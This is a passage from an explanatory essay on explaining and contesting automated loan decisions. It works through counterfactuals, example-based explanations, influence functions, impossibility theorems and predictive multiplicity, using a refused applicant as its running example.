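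Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, measured how much harder it is for refused applicants to satisfy several models than one. Jabbari trained 24 linear models of similar accuracy on the German loan data and limited how far applicants could change. Within that limit, an average of 92.5% could satisfy a given model. Only 64.4% could satisfy every model with a different change for each, and 57.2% had a single change that satisfied all 24. When the limit was two and a half times as large, Jabbari's method found such a change for 99.7%.

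Changes chosen to work on known models don't always work on unknown ones. In a separate test on the same data, Jabbari found changes that worked on 12 small neural networks for 94% of applicants. When Jabbari tried those changes on 50 new networks, they worked on all 50 for only 20%.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine a company that screens programmers partly by their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Good programmers tend to be active there, but activity doesn't make anyone a good programmer, and software can fake it. If many rejected applicants follow advice to be more active, activity stops predicting skill, and the next model may give it no weight.

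König and colleagues simulated this with college admissions data. After they retrained the model, the acceptance rate among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%, and causal recourse did just as badly. They had designed the simulation so that a symptom of ability was easier to change than a cause, so this is closer to a bad case than a typical one. Advice to change only causes of ability remained valid. This is a reason not to tell Ana to stay at her address, since another three years there may not make her more likely to repay.

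According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues address retraining by proposing that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise. If Ana makes the recommended change, she gets the loan, even if the model has changed since. This would protect her better than any of the technical methods, but it could be expensive for the lender if the model changed because of a recession. The lender could make such promises more safely if it recommended only changes that improve people's ability to repay.

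### What the answers give away

Offering several counterfactuals, or letting applicants try out their own, would solve some of these problems. But every exact answer reveals where the threshold lies for one kind of applicant. Suppose three refused applicants have one missed payment each and have lived at their addresses for one, two and three years. The lender tells them they needed incomes of 53,000, 41,000 and 39,000 euros. If they compare letters, they will notice the sudden drop in required income at two years and discover the extra deduction for recent movers.

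Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, proved that someone with enough nearest counterfactuals can exactly reconstruct a model based on decision trees. Lenders will see this as a threat to their trade secrets, but a consumer group might learn more about a lender's policy from a stack of refusal letters than from any summary the lender chose to publish.

The risk to other people's privacy is harder to justify. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei and Wang, 2026) showed that a set of counterfactuals can reveal whether someone's record was in the training data, even to an outsider who cannot run the model. Lenders can train a model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record affects it, but *Explanations Leak* (2026) found that releasing counterfactuals can substantially weaken this protection.

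Huang and Grote propose a compromise that lets people test their own counterfactuals a limited number of times. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, similarly want people to have "what-if" access for a limited set of inputs. With three or four tries, Ana could check the effect of the missed payment, a realistic raise and another year at her address, while learning little about how the model treats anyone else.

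### Checking the lender's sentence

A counterfactual does best on two of the five tests, being understandable and being specific to the person. It is also true to the decision in a way that a surrogate is not, because the lender ran the actual model on Ana's record with one entry changed. It reveals less about how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual gives no information about a model's other predictions if the model can be any differentiable function, but that it does give some if the score has a known limit on how fast it can change.

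An outsider can check the sentence by resubmitting the altered application, if the lender has kept the model it used that day. Ana could do this herself, since it takes no statistical skill or access to other applicants' files. But the test confirms only that the change would have worked. If the lender told her that she needed 15,000 euros more, the test would confirm it even if 3,000 euros more and another year at her address would have been enough. To find out whether the lender skipped an easier change, somebody has to repeat the search. The search settings matter too, since *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) showed that several common search methods can be manipulated.

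An explanation of what would have changed the result helps someone challenge a decision mainly when it happens to name an entry that is wrong. Otherwise it rarely shows that the decision was mistaken, and it doesn't show whether the rule behind the decision is lawful or sound. A lender that took points off for foreign surnames could still truthfully tell a refused applicant that a higher income would have got her the loan. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) observes that recourse usually begins after someone else has set the target.

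## Explanations by example: similar cases, typical cases and influential records

If someone else has set the target, Ana may want to know how other people have done against it. Instead of describing features, the lender could show her some past cases from its file, but it would first have to decide what kind of case to show.

A nearest neighbour is the past case whose details are closest to Ana's. A prototype is a typical member of a group, such as a typical refused applicant, and a criticism is a member that the prototypes represent badly. An influential record is a piece of training data without which Ana's result would have been different. People call all of these "examples", but whether a borrower resembles Ana doesn't determine whether that borrower's record affected her score.

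### The nearest past borrower

Suppose the file contains two former borrowers who had each missed one payment when they applied. P earned 38,000 euros, had lived at their current address for three years, and repaid the loan. Q earned 35,000 euros, had lived at their current address for one year, and defaulted. Ana has the same income as P but has lived at her address for as long as Q had, so the lender must decide how many euros of income count as much as a year at an address before it can say which borrower is more like her.

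| Scale (income in thousands of euros) | Distance to P | Distance to Q | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income gap ÷ 10, gap in years ÷ 5 | 0/10 + 2/5 = 0.4 | 3/10 + 0/5 = 0.3 | Q, who defaulted |
| Income gap ÷ 5, gap in years ÷ 10 | 0/5 + 2/10 = 0.2 | 3/5 + 0/10 = 0.6 | P, who repaid |

On the first scale, Ana reads that the most similar past borrower defaulted. On the second, she reads that the most similar borrower repaid, which sounds like a reason to lend to her. The choice of scale therefore determines whether the evidence counts for or against her. Neither scale is obviously wrong, and her score is 55 either way because the credit model's formula doesn't involve P or Q. The choice of scale also affected the counterfactuals, but each of those still described a change that would have worked.

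The lender could take the scale from the model. P's details score 69 and Q's score 52, so Q is closer to Ana's 55. But applicant 5 in the earlier table is even closer, with 53, and Ana would probably not accept her as a similar case, because she has two missed payments and four years at her address. For models made of many decision trees, *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) measures similarity by how often two people end up at the same endpoint of a tree. This is probably a better compromise, since the lender doesn't choose the scale and two people don't count as alike just because their totals are similar.

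Today's model would also refuse both borrowers, given their scores of 69 and 52. The lender knows how their loans turned out only because it approved them at the time. It will never learn whether the people it now refuses would have repaid, so a search for similar borrowers covers only those whom some earlier model or loan officer accepted.

### Typical and untypical cases

Been Kim and colleagues introduced a method for choosing prototypes and criticisms in 2016, called MMD-critic. (MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two collections of cases differ.) It works roughly like this:

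1. Define the similarity of two cases, for instance as exp(−distance), which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart.
2. Choose prototypes one at a time, so that the chosen few resemble the whole group as closely as possible. A good addition is similar to many cases but not to the prototypes already chosen.
3. For each remaining case x, calculate

average similarity of x to the whole group − average similarity of x to the prototypes.

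4. Show the cases where this gap is furthest from zero as criticisms.

We can apply this to the five refused applicants in the earlier table, using the first scale above and counting each missed payment as one unit of distance. The first prototype is Ana, and the second is applicant 10, who has three missed payments. The gap is 0.02 for applicant 8, 0.12 for applicant 5 and 0.18 for applicant 7, so applicant 7 is the criticism. The second scale gives the same three people.

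Applicant 7 is the woman with a clean payment record and a low income. Someone who saw only the two prototypes could again infer the false rule that the lender refuses people only for missed payments. Adding the criticism prevents this. But Ana learns little about her own refusal by knowing that she is typical of refused applicants.

### Whose data moved the score

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how a prediction would change if one record had been missing from the training data. The obvious way to find out is to delete the record and train the model again, but a lender with 20,000 past borrowers would have to do this 20,000 times. They adapted a technique from 1970s statistics that estimates the answer from the finished model:

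I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

Here z is a training record, including its outcome, z_test is the case we want to explain, and θ̂ is the set of weights of the trained model. The loss L measures how wrong the model is about a case, and its gradient ∇L describes how that loss changes as each weight changes. So ∇L(z, θ̂) gives the strength and direction of z's pull on the weights. The Hessian, H, is the curvature of the average loss over all the training data. The greater the curvature in a given direction, the less a single record can shift the weights that way, so multiplying by the inverse of H converts the pull into a shift in the weights. The first factor converts that shift into a change in the loss on z_test. The minus sign is there because training moves the weights towards lower loss.

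The formula gives the effect of counting z slightly more. Removing z from a training set of n records changes the loss on the test case by about −I/n. Nobody knows yet whether Ana would repay, so the lender can't calculate a loss for her, but it can use her predicted chance of repayment in place of L(z_test, θ̂).

A small example shows how accurate the influence formula is. Suppose a model predicts Ana's chance of repaying as the share of four similar borrowers who repaid. P repaid, while Q and two others defaulted, so the prediction is 25%. Removing Q would raise it to one in three, an increase of 8.3 percentage points. With squared error as the loss, the influence formula estimates an increase of 0.25/4, or 6.25 points. With 400 borrowers in the same proportions, the estimate is very close to the true increase, but both are only about 0.06 points, so removing Q barely changes Ana's prediction.

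Influential records can look nothing like the case they influence. Koh and Liang trained an image network to tell dogs from fish, and some of the training pictures that most helped it recognise one particular fish were of dogs.

Koh and Liang's best example of finding bad data is a model that predicted which diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data on about 20,000 patients included 24 children under ten, of whom three had returned. They deliberately removed 20 of the children who hadn't returned, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. The problem was not obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But when they calculated influence scores for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients.

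### How far to trust the estimates

The mathematics assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. This holds for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, but usually not for neural networks.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the results of actually retraining networks. On handwritten digits, for the test image each network got most wrong, the correlation was 0.95 for a network with 2,600 weights but only 0.24 for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training photographs, the correlation was below 0.15 for both test images they tried. Retraining was itself a noisy standard there, because two more rounds of training changed the loss on individual images even with nothing removed. *Interpretation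 of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already shown that, in a simple network, influence scores become more sensitive to tiny changes in the test case as the number of inputs grows.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues repeated the smallest of Basu and colleagues' experiments 50 times and found no significant effect of network size. They suspect that the retraining procedure causes some of the apparent fragility. But their estimates for larger image networks were poor.

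Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, give a more satisfying explanation. They traced the mismatch to five sources, and the three largest arise because the formula and retraining calculate different things. Retraining usually starts from scratch, whereas the formula starts from the finished weights. The formula includes a correction that keeps the new weights close to the old ones. And if the network wasn't fully trained, retraining also includes the effect of training for longer. The other two sources are approximation errors, which were small for most networks.

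According to Bae and colleagues, the formula accurately estimates the effect of removing a record while keeping the network's other predictions close to what they were. Across five networks trained on handwritten digits, the estimates had correlations of 0.81 to 0.99 with this effect, but only −0.55 to 0.45 with the effect of retraining from scratch without the record.

This makes the method largely usable for a developer who wants a list of suspicious records to check, but it helps Ana much less. To learn whether she would have got the loan if Q had never been in the data, she needs the decision of a model trained from scratch without Q. The lender could estimate that decision well for a logistic regression, where Bae and colleagues found that the formula closely matches retraining.

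### Methods for the models lenders use

Many decision models for tabular data are boosted trees, long sequences of small decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of the ones before. They have no smooth weights to differentiate, so they need other methods for finding influential records. Brophy and colleagues compared eight on 22 datasets. Removing one record and retraining finds the single most influential record by definition, but it did badly at finding the most influential group of records, partly because even one deletion can rearrange the trees. Its rankings had very little in common with those of the other methods, so a lender that switched methods might name a different borrower as the most influential.

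Geertsema and Lu (2023) proved in *AXIL* that each prediction from boosted trees is exactly a weighted sum of past outcomes, if the trees are trained with squared error and their structure stays fixed. Each weight measures how much the prediction moves when a past outcome changes, which differs from the effect of deleting that record. In the group of four borrowers, each has a weight of one quarter, so changing Q's outcome from "defaulted" to "repaid" raises Ana's prediction by 25 percentage points, whereas deleting Q raises it by 8.3. Geertsema and Lu also proved that such weights are generally unavailable for boosted trees trained with log-loss, the usual choice for a yes-or-no outcome such as default. The weights do exist for random forests, which average many independent trees.

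Tabular foundation models, a newer type of model, use past cases in the decision itself. They are trained in advance on tables in general, and they make a prediction by reading a set of past cases with known outcomes alongside the new one. *TICDA* (Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues, 2026) estimates the influence of each of these cases in under three seconds. Over 38 datasets, its ranking of the cases had an average correlation with the effects of actually removing them of 0.79 for one model and 0.67 for another. But these figures are for a score based on how each case affects the model's prediction about that same case. When the score was instead based on the average effect on other people's predictions, which is closer to what Ana wants to know, the second model's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.33.

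For these models the lender could skip the estimate, because removing a case requires no retraining, only another run without it. Benihaddadene and colleagues report that testing every case this way took 100 to 1,000 times as long as their method, which works out to between a few minutes and three quarters of an hour. That is too slow for a developer who runs thousands of tests, but seems acceptable when a refused applicant complains.

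Results on finding mislabelled records are mixed. Benihaddadene and colleagues gave 20% of the cases false labels, and their method ranked a mislabelled case above a correct one almost nine times out of ten. But *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026), which records influence during training and is aimed mainly at language models, reports that influence scores were no better than simpler measures at detecting false labels. Researchers are still revising the definition of influence. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores records by how much more uncertain a prediction becomes without them.

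### Is a similar case a precedent?

Lawyers often argue from past cases, so examples seem a natural way to give legal reasons. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) describes the idea behind such examples as treating similar cases similarly. A past decision should be followed unless the new case differs from it significantly.

The difficulty is deciding which similarities count as "significant". In a legal precedent, the court's stated reasons show which ones matter. Suppose a court holds a shop liable to a customer who slipped on a wet floor, because the staff knew about the spill and left it there. A lawyer defending another shop in a similar case can see that the staff's knowledge matters and the colour of the tiles doesn't. If her client's staff didn't know about the spill, she can argue that the precedent doesn't apply.

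If the lender tells Ana that she resembles Q, a neighbouring case, she can reply that she earns 3,000 euros more, but she can't tell from the letter whether this matters. Q may have come up because of the missed payment, the address or the lender's choice of scale. Q's default is also an outcome, not a decision by the lender, so it may be evidence that the lender's prediction is reasonable, but it doesn't show how the lender treats people.

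Past applications make better precedents, especially in pairs. Applicant 3 is the approved applicant nearest to Ana in the earlier table on both scales. This applicant earns less than Ana and moved more recently, but has no missed payments. If the model never penalises a higher income or a longer stay, Ana can conclude without any statistics that the missed payment made the difference.

If the lender had instead shown Ana applicant 4, who also has one missed payment but earns 60,000 euros and has lived at the same address for five years, she would have blamed her income or her move. Both sides in a court case can search the law reports for helpful cases, but Ana can't search the lender's files, so she will never find P.

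### The case for and against

Examples are easy to understand, and they can reveal things that a statement about features leaves out. A fixed model gives identical records identical scores, so Ana will not find an applicant with the same record who did better unless the lender changed its model or an employee overrode it. Applicants whose records differ slightly from hers are more useful. If the lender's model also used postcodes, and an applicant who matched Ana in everything except postcode got the loan, Ana would have good grounds for a complaint. A letter listing the main factors in her decision might not have mentioned postcodes.

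In *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) argues that people dislike such explanations, since participants in experiments judged them less fair than other kinds. Dodge's other arguments concern what a similar case can prove.

Dodge objects that distance is a poor guide to relevance. A gap that makes no difference for an applicant far from the threshold may change the decision for one close to it. Missing information makes this worse, because two people who match on the lender's three features may differ in whether they have a permanent job. Missing features weaken every kind of explanation, but they probably do the most damage to one that relies entirely on closeness.

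A similar case can also undermine the decision it is supposed to explain. In an earlier study of a model that predicted reoffending, Dodge and colleagues looked up past defendants whose recorded details were identical to those of the person in question. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of these matches had the outcome that the model predicted. Dodge sees this as a defect of the explanation, but it could equally be useful to the recipient. A loan applicant, for example, could learn that the lender's own records don't support its decision. However, a lender that chooses which examples to show would leave those cases out.

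The most serious objection is that citing neighbours is sound only if the model itself decides by comparing neighbours, and few models do. The objection is correct for Ana's credit model but weaker against examples in general, since a lender can choose a model that does work by comparison. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) describes a neural network that makes each prediction by adding up the weighted outcomes of its training cases, so the list of cases with their weights is the calculation. The lender would still have to explain why the network weighted those cases as it did.

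### The people in the examples

Dodge finally argues that the lender must still have the old records and be free to show them. Removing the name may not make a record anonymous, because a combination of ordinary details can still identify someone. A letter about Q would disclose an income, a missed payment, a recent move and a default. The more closely a record matches Ana's, the more likely she is to know the person. Someone who earns nearly the same salary and moved in the same year could be her colleague or live in her building.

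Influential records are even riskier, because Koh and Liang's formula gives more influence to records that the model fits badly. It therefore tends to pick out unusual people, such as the four children among 20,000 patients. Criticisms are also chosen for being unusual.

The lender could protect people by blurring the examples, for instance by averaging them, but the result would be less informative. The five refused applicants earn 34,600 euros and have 1.4 missed payments on average, a profile no real applicant could have. An invented applicant works better. The lender could make up someone with applicant 3's details, run the model, and give Ana the same comparison without opening anyone's file. But an invented applicant never repaid or defaulted on a loan, and Ana couldn't use one to discover that an employee had made an exception for a real applicant.

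### How examples do on the five tests

Almost anyone can understand an example. A neighbour is also specific to Ana, whereas every refused applicant would get the same prototypes. However, neighbours don't faithfully explain the decision unless the model works by comparing cases. Influence scores concern training, which happens before the decision. Even a perfect score would tell Ana whose data shaped the model's weights, not what the model did with her own.

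Ana's best evidence for challenging the decision is a pair of past applications that differ in only one respect. Influential records are more useful to an auditor. If Q, one of a group of 400 borrowers, was recorded as defaulting because of a clerical error, correcting it would raise Ana's prediction by a quarter of a percentage point, which is unlikely to change her result. An auditor who found 50 such errors would have grounds to challenge the whole model.

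These explanations are hard for anyone outside the lender to check. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) notes that gradient-based influence methods typically need access to the model's internals and a lot of computing power. Confirming that Q was the nearest borrower takes only simple arithmetic, but it requires the lender's scale and every other borrower's file, which a regulator could obtain but Ana could not.

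## What an explanation can prove in a dispute

Suppose Ana complains to an ombudsman that the refusal was a mistake, and her only evidence is the lender's explanation. Several mathematical results show that she can safely conclude little from it about how the model treats people like her unless she also knows what kind of model the lender uses.

### Which models remain possible

Günther and colleagues compare what a person can rule out before and after hearing an explanation. At first, Ana knows only that the lender's model belongs to some class F, such as all decision trees. Once she hears her result, she can discard every model in F that would have given her a different one. Call the remaining models F_predict. Once she hears the explanation, she can also discard the models that don't fit it, which leaves F_explain. The explanation is informative if

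Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0,

where S is a random list of other applicants and "F_explain on S" means all the patterns of scores that models in F_explain could give them. In other words, there must be some chance that the explanation excludes a pattern that was possible before.

Suppose Ana knows that the lender looks only at income and approves everyone above some cut-off. Her refusal at 38,000 euros shows that the cut-off is higher than that. The lender then tells her that it would have approved her at 53,000, so the cut-off is no higher than 53,000. She can now be certain that someone who earns 60,000 will get a loan. Before the explanation, a cut-off of 65,000 was still possible.

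Now suppose the lender might use any rule about income, including one that approves some bands and refuses others. A decision tree with enough questions can give each income its own branch, so it can produce any pattern of approvals and refusals for any list of other incomes while still refusing Ana and approving 53,000 euros. The explanation therefore rules out none of these patterns, and Ana can't be sure what happens even at 53,001 euros. This is essentially the whole proof for counterfactual explanations of decision trees with unlimited depth.

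A guarantee that 53,000 is the nearest income with a different result would help her, because the model would then have to refuse everyone between 23,000 and 53,000. Günther and colleagues point out that the usual search programs find a close alternative but don't guarantee that it is the closest.

They prove similar results for other methods, including anchors. An anchor is a rule that guarantees or nearly guarantees the model's decision, such as "the model refuses 95% of people who have a missed payment and have lived at their address for under two years".

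| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Local slope, which LIME approximates | any smooth function, or any polynomial | both the slope and the rate at which it changes have known limits |
| SHAP (marginal version) | a tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one feature each | the tree has a known maximum depth |
| Anchor | a tree of any depth, if the rule has exceptions | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the rule has no exceptions |
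| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree has a known maximum depth, or the score can change only at a limited rate and the lender also gives the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | none of these | always, for these classes |

If one explanation is uninformative in this sense, so is any finite number of them (for anchors, as long as the rules don't overlap). This doesn't contradict Khouna, Ferry and Vidal's proof that counterfactuals can reveal an entire tree-based model, because their proof requires counterfactuals that are actually the nearest.

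These theorems cover what Ana can conclude with certainty. A model trained on real borrowers is unlikely to approve 53,000 euros and refuse 53,001, but Günther and colleagues leave arguments based on such probabilities to future work. They also assume tabular data with continuous features, whereas Ana's missed payments are counted in whole numbers.

"Informative" is also a very low standard. If Ana knows only that the lender's tree has at most 16 levels, an ordinary counterfactual rules out no combination of decisions for any list of fewer than about 65,000 other applicants. A tree that deep can have 65,536 endpoints, enough for each applicant on the list to have a separate one.

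More importantly for Ana, the definition counts the counterfactual "You would have got the loan with no missed payment" as uninformative, because a random list of other people will almost never contain her exact record without the missed payment. But the counterfactual establishes what the model does with that record, which is the only one she cares about if the missed payment is a clerical error.

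### Reading a direction into a feature share

People also use feature shares to guess which way a change would move the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this can be no better than random guessing. Their result applies to any method, including SHAP, that meets two conditions. The shares must add up to the score's difference from the baseline, and when features don't interact, each feature's share must be the same as if the model used that feature alone.

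A model that uses only income shows why. Suppose the baseline is someone who earns 45,000 euros and scored ten points more than Ana, who earns 38,000. Her income's share must be −10, because no other feature can account for the difference. Between 38,000 and 45,000, the score might rise steadily, or it might dip at first and then climb steeply. A raise of 1,000 euros would help Ana in the first case and hurt her in the second, but the share is −10 in both.

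Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in any sufficiently rich class of models, which includes most neural networks, for any given share and any given behaviour near the person, some model has both. Suppose someone uses the shares to decide whether raising a feature would help or hurt. Their worst success rate among models where it helps and their worst among models where it hurts add up to at most 1, a total that tossing a coin also achieves.

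Such a worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one of credit applications, and checked whether the shares predicted the effect of small changes. SHAP was close to guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

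This makes their result harder to dismiss than the theorems about informativeness, although it covers fewer methods. Their theorem still holds even if the score is known to change only at a limited rate. All the methods they tested work for linear models.

Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model. Detecting whether a model responds to small changes in ten features can take about 20,000 runs, even with a limit on how fast the output changes. But the lender needs only one run to find out whether a particular raise would get Ana the loan.

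### An error somewhere nearby

Even if Ana knew exactly how the model treats applicants similar to her, she would still have to show that it was wrong about her. For Freiesleben and colleagues, this requirement separates contestation from recourse. They judge whether a decision is correct by the lender's aims. The lender wants to lend to people who will repay, and its threshold reflects how much risk it will accept.

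Ana might try to establish any of four things, listed here from the strongest to the weakest.

| Claim | Name |
|---|---|
| Ana would repay the loan. | normative contestability |
| People with Ana's true details repay often enough to meet the lender's threshold. | epistemic contestability |
| The model makes a wrong decision about someone with similar details. | somewhere contestability |
| The model's estimate is wrong for someone with similar details, though perhaps not by enough to change a decision. | somewhere inaccuracy |

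Either claim about Ana herself should make the lender reverse its decision, but the claims about someone similar shouldn't, because nearly every model makes mistakes somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that counterfactuals, LIME and anchors can support only the claims about someone similar, and only when an explanation conflicts with a correct belief about how lending should work.

Suppose the lender tells Ana that it would have approved her with an income of 41,000 euros and two years at her address. She objects that such a small difference shouldn't decide a loan. If she is right, the model is wrong about either her or an applicant who has that income and time at an address. But the lender could fix the inconsistency by refusing them both.

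They found a stranger case in the German loan data. The model refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the loan amount a positive weight, as if borrowing more made people safer. That suggests an error in the model's estimates for similar applications, but the refusal could still be correct. The case shouldn't be treated as typical, because they picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual and used a deliberately unrestricted tree. The tree was right on about 68% of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right on about 70%.

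Anchors have the same weakness. The credit model refuses everyone who has a missed payment, has lived at their address for under two years and earns less than 53,000 euros. Suppose Ana believes, correctly, that anyone who earns at least 50,000 euros should get a loan. The model is then wrong about people with her record who earn between 50,000 and 53,000, but Ana earns 38,000, so this doesn't show that it was wrong to refuse her. If she did earn 50,000, she could show that from her belief alone, without the anchor.

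### Evidence that should reverse a refusal

Wrong data is the simplest ground for reversing a decision. If Ana proves that she never missed a payment, and the model approves her corrected record, the lender can keep refusing her only by doubting its own model. A counterfactual that happens to name the incorrect entry can show that the model would approve her with that entry corrected, but she still needs a bank statement or similar evidence to prove the error. This is why Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to see their data as well as have what-if access.

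Another ground is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally accurate models can give Ana different predictions. Some of these differences come from arbitrary choices in training. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that some patients' predictions depend on a random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that a decision is hard to justify on its merits if it depends on which of several equally defensible models an institution happened to use.

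Suppose the lender could have trained 100 equally good models, of which 60 refuse Ana and 40 approve her. If approval is correct, 60 of them are wrong about her, and if refusal is correct, 40 are. A lender that picks one at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general,

chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of (share that approve, share that refuse).

This is a fact about how the lender picks its model, and it doesn't show that refusing Ana was a mistake. If the refusal is correct, the lender happened to pick one of the 60 models that get her right. Her argument is strongest when the models split almost evenly, because the lender then has hardly any more reason to refuse her than to approve her, and it is very weak if 95 out of 100 models refuse her.

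Such splits may also be uncommon. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to predict whether inmates will return to prison. They built 78 alternative models of similar accuracy and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70% of people, even though the models weighted the features quite differently. The models disagreed mostly about people close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo suggest the models may have agreed so often partly because all had to meet extra requirements, such as never raising a person's risk score for making progress in rehabilitation. If loans work similarly, this argument is more likely to help applicant 7, who scored 67, than Ana,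 who scored 55.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each inmate the lowest risk score from any of the models, which they describe as a "built-in appeal". A lender could similarly approve anyone accepted by at least one of its equally good models. In their test, this rule wrongly labelled 27.8% of the people who stayed out of prison as likely to return, compared with 43% for their basic scoring models. But it missed 31.1% of those who did return, compared with 17% for the basic models. They defend the rule for punishment, where they think doubt should favour the individual. A lender would object that it has to pay for the extra defaults. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes editing the predictions where accurate models systematically disagree, after checking on separate data that the edits improve accuracy.

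Freiesleben and colleagues' remaining ground for disputing a decision is evidence missing from the model. Suppose Ana has 30,000 euros in savings. The credit model has no field for savings, so its decision could be right for people with her income, payment record and address in general but wrong for those who also have savings. A human loan officer would probably take her savings into account. But the lender has no model that includes savings, so Ana has to argue for herself that they make her a good enough risk.

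They support this with a proof that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the lender has the best possible model both with and without it. This is true of the number of errors only when the lender's threshold is a 50% chance of repayment. Suppose a lender demands 90%, and 91% of people with a certain record repay. It approves them all and is wrong about 9%. If information about savings divides them into two equal groups that repay 93% and 89% of the time, the lender will refuse the second group and be wrong about 89% of it. The total cost of errors still cannot rise, provided bad loans and lost customers are weighted as the threshold implies. The proof also assumes that the lender gets the extra information about everyone, while in practice applicants will mostly volunteer what helps them.

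Ana can't use any of this evidence against a rule that predicts repayment well but is discriminatory, since Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave ethical objections aside. They also assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, which they acknowledge isn't true in many real disputes.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, start from disputes in which the two sides want different things. A company that explains its skin cancer software to the doctors who use it shares their interest in making it work. A lender that explains a refusal expects the applicant to use the explanation against it. Their argument about such cases runs as follows:

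1. The lender and the applicant have opposed interests.
2. The applicant can contest the decision, or do better next time, only if the explanation is true.
3. A complicated model has no single true reason for its decision, so there is no correct explanation to compare the lender's with.
4. Many different explanations are therefore admissible. They depend on the method, its settings, the reference data and the exact shape of the model.
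5. The lender makes all of these choices and can pick an explanation that suits it.
6. An outsider can't show that the lender chose wrongly, because its choice is as plausible as the alternatives.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot serve their legal purpose in a dispute, and may even make an unjustified decision look objective. Someone can also deliberately make an explanation look harmless, but their argument doesn't assume this, because ordinary choices already give the lender plenty of room to influence the explanation. On the German loan data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person.

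The claim that there is no true reason proves less than it seems to. "Why did the model refuse Ana?" may have no single answer, but "Would it have approved her without the missed payment?" has exactly one. Merrick and Taly made the same point about feature shares. All 100 counterfactuals can be true at once. The applicant's problem is that the lender decides which of them she hears, and a court can deal with that more easily than with a case in which no explanation is true.

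The two sides' interests sometimes align. A lender loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to welcome proof that a record is wrong. It has much less reason to reveal anything that might support a discrimination claim.

### What a regulator could require

A regulator could stop the lender from choosing the explanation by prescribing the method, its settings and the baseline. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows how one might state such a rule. It defines cherry-picking relative to a complete procedure for generating and ranking counterfactuals, which is fixed without regard to the explanations it produces. If the procedure ranks Ana's missed payment first and the lender tells her about her income instead, the lender has broken the rule.

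The lender would still choose the model, and that choice can affect which counterfactuals work. Bordt and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the German loan data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked on the more accurate model also worked on the less accurate one. Prescribing a method also doesn't make an explanation informative, because the results of Günther and colleagues hold even when the lender is completely honest.

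Access to the model would help more. Bordt and colleagues argue that it would also make the explanations redundant, since an examiner who can run the model should test it directly for discrimination or other faults. That seems right for a regulator auditing a lender, but less convincing for an ombudsman with thousands of individual complaints, who needs to know what to test in each case. An explanation such as "You would have got the loan without the missed payment" gives the ombudsman a claim to check in one run.

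Without access, applicants could try pooling their decisions and explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) studies whether a regulator or a group of users can verify explanations this way. But they can check an explanation of how the model behaves near Ana only against people with similar records, and there may be none when the model uses hundreds of features.

Regulators could also require lenders to say how widely an explanation applies. For a tree, lenders could disclose the maximum depth, but a depth of 16 would tell Ana almost nothing. A promise that more income never lowers a score would be far more useful. Combined with the counterfactual about 53,000 euros, that promise would mean that everyone who earns more than that and has Ana's payment record and time at the address gets the loan. Refusing even one such person would prove that the lender had said something false.

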